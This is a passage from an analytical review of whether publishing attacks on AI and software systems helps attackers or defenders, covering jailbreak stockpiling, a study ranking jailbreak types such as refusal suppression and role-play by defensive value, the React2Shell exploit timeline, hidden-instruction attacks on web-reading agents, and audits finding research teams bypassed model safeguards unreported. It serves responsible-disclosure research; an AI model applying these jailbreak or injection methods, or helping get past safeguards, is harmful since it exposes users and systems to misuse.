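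Anthropic has been more open about results that threaten no system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The most prominent result was a method for quantum computers that beats existing methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official told Wall Street Journal reporters that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

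Even for those papers, Anthropic first showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the government, and rumours of a broken internet spread in the meantime. Mowshowitz quotes one critic, Elliot Glazer, who thought the weeks of secrecy had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the people who speculated and wished that everyone had waited for the disclosure. Glazer is right on the narrow point that the lattice attack was not dangerous enough to need an embargo. But a few weeks' review was reasonable because it allowed a group of more than 20 cryptographers to publish an assessment on the same day as the papers, which probably prevented a worse misunderstanding.

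OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date for publishing the methods behind the weaknesses announced on 5 December. They could promise to publish once an agreed share of internet traffic has moved to the new standards, or by a fixed date if that comes first. Outside cryptographers would then know when they could check the work, and slow organisations would have a deadline.

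## Whether published attacks help attackers or defenders more

Even a well-timed paper can do harm if it helps attackers more than defenders. All sides of the disclosure debate make claims about which group gains more, mostly by analogy with software. There is some direct evidence about models, but it is uneven.

### The offence-defence framework

The usual framework for this question grew out of the debate over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, for instance that secrecy doesn't work and that defenders need to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether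 those arguments hold outside computer security. They took the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to pieces of knowledge. They left out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, how much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and on whether they can use it. To use it, they have to understand the paper and supply whatever it leaves out. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Authors can shift this zone by choosing what to release. A bare idea mainly helps strong teams that had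 missed it, while code also helps people who could not have written it.

Authors often add that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this should not count in favor of publishing, since every author in a field could say it. They suggest asking instead which decision the author would want the whole field to adopt.

Defenders gain from a published attack only if they didn't already know about it and can use the knowledge. How much they gain depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Software is usually easy to fix, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks are much harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy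 was to replace the whole lock system in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software. They cited criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, an attack that works because people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. They also thought that defenders were often large technology companies, which could have made the same discoveries themselves and so had less to learn from a paper. They tentatively concluded that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

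That conclusion concerns people who misuse AI against others, whereas an attack paper usually concerns people who attack the AI itself. A flaw in a model is a technical fault that may have a technical fix, so the point about social habits is weaker here. The factors still apply, but they lead to different answers for different systems. A flaw in a company's own chatbot is closer to a software bug, while one in an open-weight model is closer to the master-key problem.

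### What attackers have done

In 2022 there was little sign that criminals used the attack methods in academic papers. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports when they searched for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The researchers then looked at a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring a logo (23 pages), cropping it (20) or changing the style of the company's name (25). The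 researchers found no sign that the attackers had calculated their changes from the inner workings of a model, as is typical in academic attacks, but could not rule this out.

The sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. The analysts would therefore never have seen an adversarial example good enough to make the detector misclassify it with high confidence. This makes the study good evidence that simple tricks were common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones were rare.

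Academic papers also offered criminals little at the time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system. If few people misused this research, one reason may be that it rarely concerned systems they wanted to attack. The study predates most work on chatbots, and its case studies do not cover jailbreaks.

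Three years later, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reached a similar view from the position of a company deciding what to defend against. They compared an ordinary model with a "robust" one, which resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every mistake costs the same, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else, the two break even when

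*z* = *Ap*.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and one input in a hundred comes from an attacker, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, ignoring the extra cost of training it. That limit rises to almost nine points if a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake.

Raff and colleagues also rated how realistic each kind of attack is for an average company. They judged evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, and poisoning unrealistic. They considered model stealing and data extraction solvable by other means. These ratings are judgements rather than measured rates. The poisoning rating looks less secure since the 250-document study, because one of their reasons was that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere.

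Raff and colleagues' eight case studies are more informative. Most were academic demonstrations or flaws that outsiders reported to the owner. In the clearest case of criminal harm, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government tax office's face-recognition check and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues do not connect this fraud to any particular attack paper. They also excluded cases in which people fooled a system by hand and did not cover jailbreaks, so their list cannot show how often people copy jailbreaks from papers.

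Saxe observes in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that criminals have adopted AI tools gradually, although the tools cost almost nothing and require no special skill. A criminal who has a method still has to find victims and turn access into money. This is a reason to doubt that each new attack paper produces a wave of attacks, but Saxe's article is an opinion piece about AI in cybercrime, and jailbreaks may spread differently.

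### Misuse that nobody would see

A low count of incidents would be less reassuring if the best attackers were saving their best jailbreaks for later. The post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offers a simple model of why they might. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block. An attacker who saves it may be able to use it on a more capable model, where it is worth more.

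Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that its chance of still working halves in that time. Suppose also that its value grows by one unit each time models double in capability, which takes *τ* months. The expected value of waiting *t* months is then

2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/*τ*).

A jailbreak's expected value is highest if the attacker waits for a time *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, where *h* is the jailbreak's half-life and *τ* is the doubling time, or uses it immediately if that number is negative. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, so a jailbreak with a half-life of a year is worth saving for 13 months. By then it has only a 47% chance of working, but it is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is under about three months, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak immediately.

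The post provides no data on what attackers do. Its argument is based on the habits of groups that stockpile software flaws, and its numbers depend on guesses about how value grows. The model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak at a single moment, but a careful attacker might use one a few times a month without much risk of discovery.

Even if the post is right, it mostly concerns attacks that are still secret. Developers can see a published jailbreak too, so it probably won't work for long, and anyone who copies it has a reason to hurry. Misuse of published jailbreaks should therefore show up soon after publication, at least on models that a company runs and monitors. If researchers find and report a jailbreak that criminals were saving, they may even make it useless before anyone uses it, and incident counts would not include that benefit.

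Misuse of open-weight models could be common without appearing in any company's logs, because someone who runs a jailbroken model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer.

### What defenders gain

Attack research has led defenders to repair real systems. The fixes to OpenAI's and Google's APIs, to ChatGPT and to several image datasets all followed private warnings and came before the papers were published. They are direct evidence that warning owners privately helps defenders, but much weaker evidence that publication does. The partial defences that followed the 2022 proof of undetectable backdoors are better evidence for publication, since one of them came from a researcher who was not involved in the original work.

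Publishing an attack does not help defenders who never use the research. Raff and colleagues describe the case of Cylance, an antivirus product. Outsiders found they could make it accept malicious files by adding text it associated with harmless ones. Researchers had described much the same attack on spam filters in 2005, and later papers described possible defences. Cylance's remedy reportedly included a more robust model, but only after the outsiders had rediscovered the attack and used it on the product.

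In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (July 2026) tried to measure how much each jailbreak helps a defender. They used examples of ten types of attack to build defences for small language models, then scored each defended model from 0 to 1 on tests they had set aside.

An attack's contribution depends on which others the defender already has, because two similar attacks may teach the same lesson. The researchers therefore used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among partners. It takes every possible order in which the defender could add the attacks, notes how much the score changes when a given attack joins, and averages the changes:

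credit for attack *a* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier attacks and *a*) − *v*(earlier attacks)],

where *v* is the score of a model defended with those attacks.

Suppose an undefended model scores 0.2. It scores 0.6 after learning from attack A alone, 0.5 from B alone, and 0.7 from both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.3. B adds 0.3 or 0.1, so its credit is 0.2. The two credits add up to the full improvement of 0.5.

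Ten attacks can form 1,024 combinations, and each requires building and testing another defended model. Researchers retrained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the attacks and used the results from 200 combinations to predict the scores of 100 others, with an average error of 0.067.

The finding most relevant to publication came from a different experiment, on Meta's Llama-3-8B. Zhou and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they broke the undefended model, and again by how much each one helped when it was the only attack in the defence. The two rankings had a correlation of just 0.215, where 1 would mean identical orders. Three of the attacks illustrate the difference:

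| Type of attack | Success against the undefended model | Rank by success | Score of the model defended with it | Rank by defensive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimised suffix (a computed string added to the request) | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression (telling the model not to refuse) | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Role-play attacks never worked against one model, but examples of them made one of the best defences. Researchers who publish attacks usually compete on success rates, so a paper can report a high rate and still give defenders little. This fits the complaint that readers learn too little from most new jailbreak papers.

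The evidence for this is thin, though. With only ten attacks, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one, and the scores in the table are close together. The defence in this experiment placed examples of attacks in the model's instructions instead of retraining the model, so the ranking might change under safety training.

A third experiment, on Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, gives more support for choosing attacks by success rate. The score also penalized the model for refusing harmless requests. The undefended model scored 0.196. Using the two most successful attacks raised this to 0.572, below the 0.618 average for five random pairs. Using the four most successful raised it to 0.861, compared with an average of 0.534 for random sets of four. The researchers' own selection method did best in both cases, scoring 0.854 with two attacks and 0.940 with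 four.

These experiments show that defenders can use attacks to build better defences, at least for small models in a laboratory. A developer who received the same examples privately could have built the same defence, so the experiments do not show that the attacks had to be public. Publication is most useful to defenders whom the finder would not have thought to contact, and to researchers who want to compare many attacks at once, as Zhou and colleagues did.

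### React2Shell

Software security has much better records than machine learning of what attackers do after publication. A recent example is React2Shell, a flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. It let anyone run commands on an affected server by sending a single web request, without logging in. According to Wiz's *Critical Vulnerabilities in React and Next.js*, 39% of the cloud environments the company examined contained a vulnerable version.

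Lachlan Davidson, who found the flaw described in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025), followed coordinated disclosure and reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025. The developers announced the flaw and released a patch on 3 December. They had also warned companies that filter web traffic, some of which could protect their customers from the moment of the announcement. Davidson kept the working exploit private to give people time to install the patch.

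Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit React2Shell within hours of its announcement. The first exploit code to circulate did not work, but people tried it anyway. According to Wiz, Amazon saw several groups linked to China experimenting with such early code on 4 December.

By Davidson's count, a working exploit became public about 30 hours after the announcement, and he released his own versions several hours after that. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms one was available by 21:30 UTC on 4 December. Wiz dates the earliest successful break-ins it found to 06:00 UTC on 5 December, eight and a half hours later.

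JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a server on which intruders installed a cryptocurrency-mining program less than an hour after Wiz's first cases. Several other groups broke into the same server over the next two days. Its owner found out only when a visitor reported that somebody had replaced the website with a message in four languages urging people to install the patch.

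The order of events alone doesn't prove that the published code caused the attacks. Datadog's *CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)* (2025) provides stronger evidence, because the company could see which code each attempt used. People were plainly copying published exploits. They first used the one that did not work, switched to the first working one after its release, and switched again when Davidson's appeared.

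Some of the people using the exploit code were defenders. Datadog attributes part of the traffic to legitimate security companies. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) reports that most successful exploits came from red teams testing systems, though it also found several hundred compromised machines. The same code helped both organisations checking their servers and criminals breaking into them.

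It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had published an exploit. A skilled programmer could find the flaw by studying the public patch, and Wiz had already built an exploit that it was withholding. One finder could not have delayed publication for long by staying silent, but website owners might have had a few more days to install the patch if everyone had. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider what rule everyone should follow matters here, because each researcher could truthfully say that somebody else was about to publish.

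Douglas McKee of Rapid7 defends publication in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He makes the familiar argument that sophisticated attackers don't need public code, and adds that defenders can now use an AI model to turn an exploit into detection rules within seconds. The React2Shell case supports his view that public code is useful for testing. It gives less support to his claim about sophisticated attackers, since some of the groups Amazon observed tried other people's broken code before a good version existed.

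AI is changing which attackers benefit from published exploit code. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), Heelan had agents built on two language models attack a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code, and they produced more than 40 different exploits. More attackers can therefore do without public code. But AI also helps people use code they would not have understood. In *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (2026), Darktrace describes AI-written malware that exploited the React2Shell flaw and argues that such help lets low-skilled attackers build effective tools quickly. Whichever effect is larger, withholding a software exploit may soon matter less, because agents can also rebuild many attacks from a description.

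### How far the comparison carries over to models

For software, there is direct evidence that attackers change what they do within hours of attack code becoming public. The claim that public jailbreaks or backdoors have the same effect rests mostly on analogy with software, and the analogy fits some attacks better than others.

The evidence on whether publication leads to misuse is weakest for backdoors and data poisoning. Someone with the React2Shell exploit could scan the internet for vulnerable servers and start making money the same day. Someone with a poisoning method has to get poisoned data into a training set, wait for a developer to train on it, and then find a use for the compromised model. Misuse might take a year to appear, and by then it would be hard to link to a paper.

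Adversarial examples are also less reliable than software exploits. Microsoft describes the public React2Shell exploits as almost 100% reliable. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those who knew everything about it. Attackers gain less from a published method when they have to adapt it to each target.

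Jailbreaks are closer to the software case, since a person can copy one and try it within minutes. A company that runs a chatbot can respond more easily than React's developers could, because it can block a known prompt for all its users without asking thousands of website owners to install anything. For open-weight models, the comparison with a patched flaw understates the risk of publication.

The closest match to React2Shell may be an attack on AI agents that read web pages or emails and then act for their users. An attacker could place the same hidden instructions in front of thousands of agents at once, much as the React2Shell attackers sent the same request to thousands of servers. Attackers could also profit immediately by stealing through the agents. They would probably copy a published, working attack of this kind as quickly as people copied the React2Shell exploits.

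AI companies could replace some of this analogy with direct evidence. They could search their records of what people send to their models to see how often a jailbreak's wording or method appeared before its publication and in the weeks afterwards, as Datadog did with exploit code. They would have to separate researchers from criminals, and clever attackers would rephrase the prompt, which would make their attempts harder to count. But even a rough count for 20 or 30 published jailbreaks that noted which ones led to a fix would be better evidence about models than another software case.

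## Whether required ethics statements change what authors do

Until companies publish such counts, authors have to judge for themselves whether an attack paper will do more harm than good. Conferences that require ethics statements hope that writing one will make authors judge more carefully and change their plans if necessary. Several teams have looked for signs of this by counting how many papers in large samples discuss misuse or describe precautions, such as reporting a flaw to the affected system's owner.

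### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

The ethics statement NeurIPS introduced in 2020 was compulsory for only one year, but it left many statements to study. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined those written by researchers working on attacks and defences. They searched the titles of accepted papers for terms such as "attack", "poison" and "robust", discarded irrelevant results and kept 91 papers. At least two of the four team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions, then discussed any disagreements until they settled on a single answer.

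Three of the 91 papers had no statement. Of the 88 statements, 58 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or its plans for future work. Only 45 mentioned any negative effect. Security risks were the most common, appearing in 23 statements (26%), and the risk was usually that someone would use a published attack to do harm. Five statements discussed the ethics of doing the research itself.

The figure for misuse is less damning than it looks, because the sample mixes attack papers with defence papers and Albert and colleagues do not report the two separately. Someone who has made a classifier harder to fool may have little misuse to warn about. The 58 statements that mostly repeated the paper are harder to excuse, since NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss the good and bad consequences for society.

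The team also examined authors' assumptions. In 62 statements, authors treated resistance to attack as desirable whatever the model was for, and in 38 they described attackers as bad and defenders as good. Albert and colleagues object that people sometimes have good reasons to attack a model, for example to avoid facial recognition. Artists who use Glaze do something similar. The objection also complicates coordinated disclosure, although the team does not discuss this. If a flaw lets protesters evade a surveillance system, telling the owner first helps the owner fix it. Authors who assume that the owner should always be protected are unlikely to consider this in an ethics statement.

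Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, studied all 1,898 accepted papers from that year, on every subject. They measured the length of each statement automatically, read the 361 that had 60 words or fewer, and judged that 185 authors or teams (10%) had opted out, typically by writing that a statement was "not applicable". The median statement had 138 words. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 and covered misuse in detail.

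The rule clearly led authors to write statements. NeurIPS had told authors of very theoretical work that they could skip the discussion, yet 75% of those in the "Theory" category attempted one. It is less clear how much thought they gave it. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of NeurIPS authors by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement and almost half less than one. But 16% had sought outside help, which some might not have done without the requirement.

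Authors also emphasized benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. The measure is crude, as they admit, because an author can claim a benefit, such as a use in medicine, without using any of these words. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a closer reading of 300 statements, supports the finding. Some authors in that sample left out negative effects, denied that there were any or mentioned them only briefly.

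Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives more than the authors. NeurIPS required a statement but gave little guidance and set no standard for its quality. Describing a serious risk honestly took more work than writing two vague sentences, and NeurIPS offered no reward for doing so.

### Eighty papers on language security

To look for action as well as discussion, Lent and colleagues searched the ACL's archive for papers on adversarial examples, backdoors and the reconstruction of private data, and selected 80 peer-reviewed ones from 2019 to 2024. For each paper they recorded whether the authors discussed ethics, mentioned misuse, reported a coordinated disclosure and provided code. They first checked the sections where such material usually appears, then searched the rest of the text for related words. Their search terms did not include jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence about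 jailbreak papers.

Authors did not discuss ethics in 41 of the 80 papers, and they mentioned misuse in 30 (37%). They mentioned it most often in papers on backdoors (19 of 33), followed by adversarial examples (8 of 33) and data reconstruction (3 of 14). Harm may be easier to imagine for a backdoor, which someone has to plant deliberately, than for an adversarial example, which researchers often treat as a test of a model's reliability.

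The team's appendix lists its answers for every paper, so the papers that discussed ethics can be counted by year. None of the six papers from 2019 and 2020 did, but 12 of the 19 from 2021 did. Ashurst and colleagues mention that EMNLP, one of the main language conferences, had by then introduced a requirement like that of NeurIPS. The timing suggests that such rules had some effect, although six papers are a poor baseline. The share then fell to about half (27 of 55) for papers from 2022 to 2024.

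Fifty of the papers in the appendix presented an attack, sometimes together with a defence. Of the 23 that mentioned misuse, 20 came with code, compared with 16 of the 27 that did not. The numbers are small, and conscientious authors may be more likely both to discuss misuse and to share their work. But there is no sign here that authors who recognised the danger were more reluctant to release the attack.

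The 29 papers (36%) that were effectively closed-source should not be counted as cautious. Only 7 of them mentioned misuse, and some linked to an empty repository, which an author concerned about safety would be unlikely to do.

None of the 80 papers reported a coordinated disclosure. The choice of models partly explains this. Many of the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, which had no outside owner to warn. Others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, freely downloadable models that were well behind the best by the time of the audit. Google and Meta still distribute official versions, so researchers could have notified them, but neither company could have fixed the copies already in use. Testing an attack on many models also makes disclosure harder, because researchers must contact each owner separately.

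These reasons do not cover every case. Some of the papers dealt with newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, and their authors did not say whether they had contacted the company. They may have done so, but readers cannot tell, and Lent and colleagues recorded only what authors declared.

### AI agents for penetration testing

Happe and Cito asked whether authors who recognise a risk also do something about it. They studied research on AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These agents carry out such attacks with little supervision. The risk is plain, because anyone who obtains one can use it to attack a system whose owner has not agreed.

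Happe and Cito collected 54 papers presenting agents of this kind. They found 35 through a database of academic publications and 19 more, all preprints, by following citations to two early papers. They assessed each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules, rating most points as explicit, partial, absent or not applicable. One of them first coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with the other. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement. Five of the papers were their own, and they marked these in the results.

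| What authors reported | Papers | Share of the 54 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safeguards for the experiment | 49 | 91% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 37 | 68% |
| Recognition of dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Both benefits and harms | 24 | 44% |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 | 31% |
| A concrete mitigation | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 | 7% |

The most informative contrast is between the first and sixth rows. Authors kept their agents in isolated test networks, for example, or had a person approve each command. These precautions stop an agent from attacking the wrong computer during the experiment, but they offer no protection once someone else has the agent and can remove them.

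Happe and Cito counted a mitigation as concrete only if it reduced the danger to people outside the laboratory. They accepted four kinds: reporting a new vulnerability to its owner, telling a model's provider how the authors had bypassed its safeguards, restricting access to the agent for stated security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. They excluded general advice, such as installing updates. Including it would have raised the share from 15% to about a third.

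One team found new vulnerabilities and reported them. Nine teams deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards to make it attack, and none said they had told the provider. Three teams did contact providers about dangerous abilities they had seen, but Happe and Cito did not count this as reporting a bypass. The code for 21 agents was public, and 6 more papers printed the prompts that drive the attack. Only four teams said they were restricting access for security reasons.

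Happe and Cito describe the difference between 57% and 15% as a gap of roughly four to one. Both are shares of all the papers, so they do not directly show how many authors recognised a risk and then acted on it. Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, 7 included a concrete mitigation, compared with 1 of the 23 that did not mention it. Authors who named the risk may therefore have been somewhat more likely to act, but the difference is small enough to be chance. They were clearly more likely to offer at least general advice, which appeared in 16 of the 31 papers and 2 of the 23.

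Authors who released code or prompts also recognised dual use more often than those who did not (70% versus 44%). The pattern is similar in the language security papers. Some authors may have discussed the danger because they had already decided to release something dangerous, in which case the statement did not influence the decision.

The result depends heavily on what counts as mitigation or as recognition of risk, so Happe and Cito also counted as charitably as they could. They assumed that everyone who had not released code was withholding it for safety, even if the paper gave no reason, and they accepted general advice as mitigation. They also assumed that anyone who had protected the experiment understood the danger of misuse. On that reading, 52 papers showed recognition of the risk and 38 contained a mitigation, a ratio of 1.37 to one.

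The recount's figure of 38 papers with a mitigation is almost certainly too high, because authors often fail to release code for reasons unrelated to safety. Its figure of 52 for recognition is probably too high as well, because a researcher may isolate an agent simply to avoid breaking the university's network. If Happe and Cito had kept their original figure of 31 for recognition, it would have been lower than the figure for mitigation. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the definitions, but the finding that nine teams bypassed a model's safeguards and reported none of the bypasses does not.

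Only 37% of the papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required in 2026. Happe and Cito, who collected the papers in June 2026, do not blame the authors, because most of the papers predate the requirement. They treat the results as a baseline for measuring later papers.

The rules could not have applied to most of this research. Only two of the 54 papers the audit lists appeared at any of the six conferences, one at USENIX Security in 2024 and one at AsiaCCS in 2025. The others came out in journals, at other conferences or as preprints. A strict rule at a leading conference may improve the papers there without much effect on the supply of attacking agents.

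### What the counts can show

All these audits measure what authors reported. An author may warn a company and not mention it, or promise to restrict access and then send the code to anyone who asks. The audits also miss projects that researchers abandoned because they seemed too dangerous, although stopping such projects may be the most important thing an ethics rule can achieve.

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, had the same difficulty with a much larger sample. They examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences in 2024, when discussing ethics was still optional. Three of them coded the first papers together, two continued independently until they had covered 460, and single coders did the rest. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers (73%). In 257 (22%) the authors mentioned disclosing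 vulnerabilities, and in 159 (14%) they weighed risks against benefits or described how they had reduced the risks.

Most of the 839 papers were about proofs, system designs or ways of detecting vulnerabilities, and many of those may have had few ethical issues to discuss. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also concluded that readers can rarely reconstruct an author's deeper reasoning from a published paper. Even the share of papers that discuss ethics varies with the method used to count them. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found some discussion of ethics in 27% of the 2024 papers, while Hantke and colleagues, who searched papers from the same conferences and year for typical ethics vocabulary, found it in 22%.

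Among the 2020 NeurIPS papers, which had to include a statement, 26% mentioned a security risk, while 57% of the penetration testing papers, most of which had no such requirement, recognised dual use. The papers' subjects probably explain much of the difference, because an agent that breaks into computers has an obvious harmful use and a more robust classifier does not. The difference therefore does not show that the requirement discouraged candour.

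To isolate the effect of requiring an ethics statement, researchers would need to compare similar papers written with and without the requirement. They could do this with papers from 2025, when USENIX Security required an ethics section in every submission and the other three leading conferences did not. USENIX (2026) has made the section optional again for 2027. Sri Ramulu and colleagues have already supplied figures for 2024. As an invented example, suppose the share of papers reporting a disclosure rose from 25% to 37% at USENIX Security between 2024 and 2025, and from 20% to 27% at the others. Something other than the rule would probably explain seven points of the twelve-point rise at USENIX Security, and the rule might explain the other five.

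Even those five points could be misleading, because authors with a required ethics section have an obvious place to mention a disclosure they would have made anyway. A better study would use evidence from outside the papers, such as companies' records of when they received reports. Counting code releases would work less well because USENIX introduced its policy on sharing code in the same year.

Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, and more than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as the starting point for new papers. But two junior researchers said they had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so copying may be more common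 than the interviews suggest.

The interviews also suggest that review can change what authors do. If reviewers notice that authors have not warned a system's owner about a flaw, the authors can often still do so before the final decision. One interviewee's reason for making the section compulsory was that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to their work, and these authors would skip a voluntary section.

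### Remedies that require action

Happe and Cito end with a checklist for authors who build attacking agents, and Lent and colleagues give advice to anyone who works on language security. Authors would have to take some action to follow some of these recommendations, but could follow others just by giving an explanation.

| Recommendation | Proposed by | Can authors comply by writing alone? |
|---|---|---|
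| Include a separate ethics section | Happe and Cito | Yes |
| Identify who gains and who loses, and justify publishing | Happe and Cito | Yes |
| Describe concrete ways to misuse the work | Happe and Cito | Yes |
| Consider how better models would change the risk | Happe and Cito | Yes |
| Reduce each harm or list it as unresolved | Happe and Cito | Yes, by listing it |
| Advise defenders how to protect themselves | Happe and Cito | Yes, but useful advice may need new research |
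| Explain any decision to withhold code | Lent and colleagues | Yes |
| Design the study from the start to limit harm | Lent and colleagues | No |
| Consult an ethics board if the work involves other people or their systems | Happe and Cito | No |
| Report vulnerabilities to their owners | Both | No |
| Report bypassed safeguards to the model's provider | Happe and Cito | No |

An author can satisfy the item on reducing harms, for example, by writing that criminals might use the agent and that this risk remains, which is useful to readers but doesn't protect anyone. Happe and Cito expect the conferences' rules to have the same weakness, since authors can meet most of them by documenting who might be harmed and how. They want conferences to ask explicitly about the conditions of release and about help for defenders. However, their own checklist has no separate item on whether to release the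 code, a decision that matters a great deal for an agent that anyone can download and redirect.

The duty to report bypassed safeguards would probably change authors' behavior the most, because none of the nine teams it applied to said they had done so. Reporting takes little effort when authors already know which company's model they used, though the company may not welcome the report. Happe and Cito also want authors to consult an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, even if the target is a practice system, because a mistake could send the agent to a stranger's computer.

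Lent and colleagues give more specific advice on timing: authors should contact those responsible 60 to 90 days before publishing and say in the paper that they did. Such a statement is easier to check than a promise to act responsibly. For open-weight models, they recommend a best effort to reach the developer or the website hosting the model. For models from smaller developers, they suggest emailing the developer or opening an issue on the platform that hosts the model. Email is safer for a serious flaw, since issues on platforms such as GitHub are usually public.

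They also ask authors who withhold code to consider whether they should publish the attack at all. This question is more useful early in a project, when the answer could still change the paper, than on a form that authors fill out on deadline day, when the experiments are over and few will decide against publishing.

Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed would like a template similar to the NeurIPS checklist. It would save time and prevent rejections over a missing heading, but ticking boxes would make it even easier for authors to comply without changing what they do. A conference could partly avoid this by asking for facts that reviewers can verify. When someone is responsible for fixing a flaw, authors could give the date they reported it and show reviewers the correspondence in confidence. If there is no one to report it to, they could list what they are withholding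 and who may have access. Reviewers would still have to judge whether those steps were enough.
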